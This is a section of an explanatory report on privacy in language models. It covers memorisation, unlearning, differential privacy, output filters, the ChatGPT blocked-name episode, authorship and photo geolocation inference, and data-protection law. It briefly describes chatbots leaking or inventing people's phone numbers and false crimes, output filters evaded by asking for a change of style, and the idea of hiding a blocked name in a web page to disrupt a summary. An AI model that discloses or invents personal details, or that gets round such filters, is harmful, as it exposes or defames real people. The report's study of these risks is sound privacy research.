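*Hubble* (2025) tested other precautions by inserting sensitive text into the training data of open models. A password that appeared once in a small training set was easier to memorise than the same password in a larger one. Models could also forget sensitive text that appeared early in training and never again. The researchers therefore recommend diluting such text and placing it early.

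Placing personal information early in training does not always prevent its disclosure. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports 177 email addresses that models did not reproduce soon after training on them but did reproduce later, after training on similar names. Removing text with overlapping names from the later training data stopped the models from producing 167 of these addresses.

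Developers can also filter out personal data. Pattern-matching software finds email addresses and phone numbers quickly, but *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that it can't recognise a name it has never seen. Image filters also miss many faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examined CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, and estimated that the collection's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million real faces. The collection also contained credit card numbers, passport numbers and at least 136,000 images of people's CVs.

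Removing one person's details can even expose someone else's. Borkar and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on text containing Enron email addresses, each inserted once, and gave it 25,000 prompts. They deleted from the training data every address the model produced, then trained again from the same starting point. The new model produced different addresses. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts yielded none. Models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses, so random variation in training does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that the newly exposed addresses were already close to being memorised.

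### Removing a fact from a trained model

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable method is to retrain without that data, but retraining a large commercial model for every deletion request would be impractical. Faster methods adjust the existing weights.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for reducing disclosures from models they had trained further on sensitive documents, including 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. UnDial lowers the probability of an unwanted name in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to match the altered predictions. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of passages to prefer the one with the personal details masked.

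These two methods gave the most consistent balance between privacy and performance. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one example. It reduced one measure of leakage in the hospital data by more than 60%, the largest reduction of any method, but training was unstable. Combining it with preference training did not give the benefits of both. When the researchers sampled many answers to each prompt, the combined model leaked more names than a model with preference training alone.

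Unlearning suits cases like Fernando's, because he can tell a company exactly which number to suppress. It is less useful to people who don't know that a model has memorised their details. Testing a model with a few prompts also can't establish that a fact is gone, since ChatGPT failed to complete passages that it had produced in response to a different prompt.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. Suppose two collections of training data, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an extra example. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

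Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality limits how much one example can change the probability of any result. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values give more privacy. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit.

Suppose the extra example is the forum post in which the woman from the bicycle shop case gave her number. A model trained without the post would have a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of guessing the last four digits if asked once. The table shows the highest probability the guarantee allows for a model trained with the post, ignoring δ.

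| ε | e^ε | Highest probability of producing her digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real model may leak much less. To achieve the guarantee, the training software calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the sum of the capped changes.

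Google used differential privacy from the start to train a model with one billion weights, keeping ε at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that a test on about a million samples of the model's training data detected no exact or approximate memorisation. The same kind of test detected memorisation in every ordinary version of Gemma.

The guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If the woman's number appears in seven sequences, the multiplier can grow from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which removes the limit in this example. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, so removing duplicates still matters.

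Differential privacy greatly reduces a model's quality. VaultGemma, which was trained with it from the start, answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Applying differential privacy only when training an existing model further also lowers quality. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama model's score on one standard task, AG, fell from 0.90 to 0.75 at ε = 3. Weakening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 raised the score only to 0.77.

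A model trained with differential privacy may also invent more. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on made-up facts. Without privacy protection, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data, but with ε at 13 or below it learned none, not even those that appeared 60 times in each pass.

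When the models had failed to learn something, they wrote something false instead of leaving it out. Differential privacy could therefore replace some leaked phone numbers with invented ones, which may still reach a stranger.

### Filters, refusals and the name ChatGPT could not write

An output filter checks a model's answer before or while the user sees it. It can block a phone number that the model memorised, received from a search or invented, but only if it recognises the number. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Ippolito and colleagues in which a filter blocked every word-for-word copy of the training data, but prompts that asked for a slight change of style still extracted the memorised information. Similarly, a filter that looks for ten digits could miss a phone number spelled out in words.

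In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Some were obviously connected to complaints about chatbots. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented. Scorza was a member of Italy's data protection authority.

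OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer" and that it was working on a fix. ChatGPT was soon able to write that name again, but the other blocked names remained blocked at first. Some users suspected that the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild had requested the block, but he denied it.

ChatGPT's name filter drew attention to the people it was apparently meant to protect, because anyone could test a list of names and see which ones stopped ChatGPT. The filter also affected everyone who shared a blocked name, and somebody could have hidden a blocked name in a web page to interrupt ChatGPT's summary of it. A general refusal to give private contact details would reveal less, because users would get the same response whether or not the person had complained.

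How often a model refuses can depend on how people reach it. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to name the writer of each of 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code, but for only 14 through a direct connection. A privacy test of one product may therefore be a poor guide to another that uses the same model.

When facts come from outside the model, removing the source is usually better. A user can withdraw permission to use their location or delete a saved memory, and a website owner can take down a page. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that people can easily imagine inspecting and deleting a product's saved memories, but not the contents of a model's weights.

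### Hiding from inference

Deleting old posts does not change the weights of any model already trained on them. It could still keep the posts out of future models' training data, provided the developer crawls the web again and no archive has kept a copy.

Rewriting a new text with AI only partly hides who wrote it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts twice to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning, then asked Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 who had written them. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 16.8% to 10.4% and Argon's from 10.0% to 6.9%. On private peer reviews, both fell from about 41% to 15%. The rates changed least for papers and stories, probably because their subject matter reveals the author. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the writer of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Desai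 and colleagues did not test the rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which named authors more often than either model.

Removing a photograph's GPS data leaves all the visual clues in place. Shi and colleagues found that painting over the telling details reduced the share of photographs that GPT-5-mini located within a kilometre from 17.0% to 10.9%. Their own method, GeoShift, reduced it to 2.5% and costs about six cents a picture, but it works by planting false clues, so the result is a false picture. It changes about three details in each photograph. In one example, it changed "Berkeley" to "Sydney" on a sign and replaced an American flag with an Australian one.

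GeoShift works less well if the attacker asks for several guesses. When Gemini 3 Flash could name three places, at least one was within a kilometre of the true location for 9.0% of the altered photographs, compared with 3.8% for a single guess. In 65% of the GeoShift failures the researchers examined, the model had detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. Someone who posts several pictures of their street would also need to make the same false changes in all of them.

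### What people can ask for under the law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data and has no general exemption for information already public. It can apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies mainly to larger businesses, gives some similar rights but excludes most public information.

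| Request | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data and available information about its source | The personal information a business has collected |
| Correction | Inaccurate data | Inaccurate information |
| Erasure | If the data is no longer needed or its use is unlawful, among other grounds | Only information collected from the person |
| Objection | To uses based on public or "legitimate interests" | No general right, but people can opt out of sale or sharing |
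| Normal time limit | One month | 45 days |

These rights have exceptions, including for freedom of expression. A company that receives an objection under the GDPR can keep using the person's data if it has compelling reasons that override their interests. Using public data can also be lawful. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, finding in a preliminary ruling that the company could rely on legitimate interests.

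California's CCPA excludes publicly available information, including information that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made public. It therefore probably would not cover the woman's forum post, although the GDPR would. A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it, but left the exclusion in place. California's Delete Act may help more with cases like Grok's disclosure of home addresses, because it lets residents send one deletion request to all registered data brokers.

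It is less clear how these rights apply to weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or obtaining it through questions, is insignificant. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that language models do not store personal data. KC and colleagues conclude that memorisation is a form of processing and needs a legal justification even if nobody extracts the data. They acknowledge that weights contain no separate record for a company to show, correct or delete.

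### How companies and regulators have responded

Daniel Abraham, whose number Gemini gave out as a payment app's support line, wrote to Google on 17 March 2026 and first heard back on 4 May. That 48-day wait is longer than either law normally allows. A company can take longer over a difficult request, but it must tell the person about the delay within the original period. Whether either law applied depends on where Abraham lived and what he asked for.

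Even a quick reply may not offer what the person wants. In April 2024 noyb, the group that later took up Holmen's case, filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and that it could block the date when users asked about him by name only by blocking everything else about him too.

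Holmen's complaint is still unresolved and is now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, as Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* in October 2026. Jansen argues that an invented statement can count as personal data if it appears to be factual. On that view, Holmen could invoke the right to correction even though ChatGPT made up the murders.

The Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, says the Commission has been in talks with several of them about AI agents, personalised tools and model training. Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, says it has ordered a chatbot app to comply with the GDPR.

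### Should developers remove every phone number?

Subramani and colleagues recommend that developers filter and anonymise personal details aggressively before training. Phone numbers are good candidates for removal because a model learns little about language from them, they go out of date, and a product that needs one can look it up. Removing them would also protect people who never discover that a chatbot gives out their number.

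The main practical objection is that software often mistakes other numbers for phone numbers. The researchers' detector flagged about 1.28 million strings in the Pile as North American phone numbers without a country code, but they estimate that only 22% were real. One false match was 2147483647, which programmers use often and which begins with a Dallas area code. Deleting it could damage examples of computer code. But deleting every flagged string would remove only about one token in 60,000, assuming each string takes up five tokens. The detector would also miss numbers from outside North America, such as Fernando's.

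Some phone numbers are worth keeping, including those of emergency services and crisis lines. A developer could exempt numbers that appear on an official list, but searching for the number would still be safer because a memorised one can go out of date.

Removing phone numbers from the training data would not stop a model from inventing new ones, since it could still learn their format from any that the filter missed. Replacing each number with a marker such as "phone number removed" might work better than deleting it, because the model would learn to write the marker where a number would go. The developer would still need to train the model to look up a number or reply that it doesn't have one. Otherwise, a customer who asks for the repair desk's number could still get an invented one and reach a stranger.
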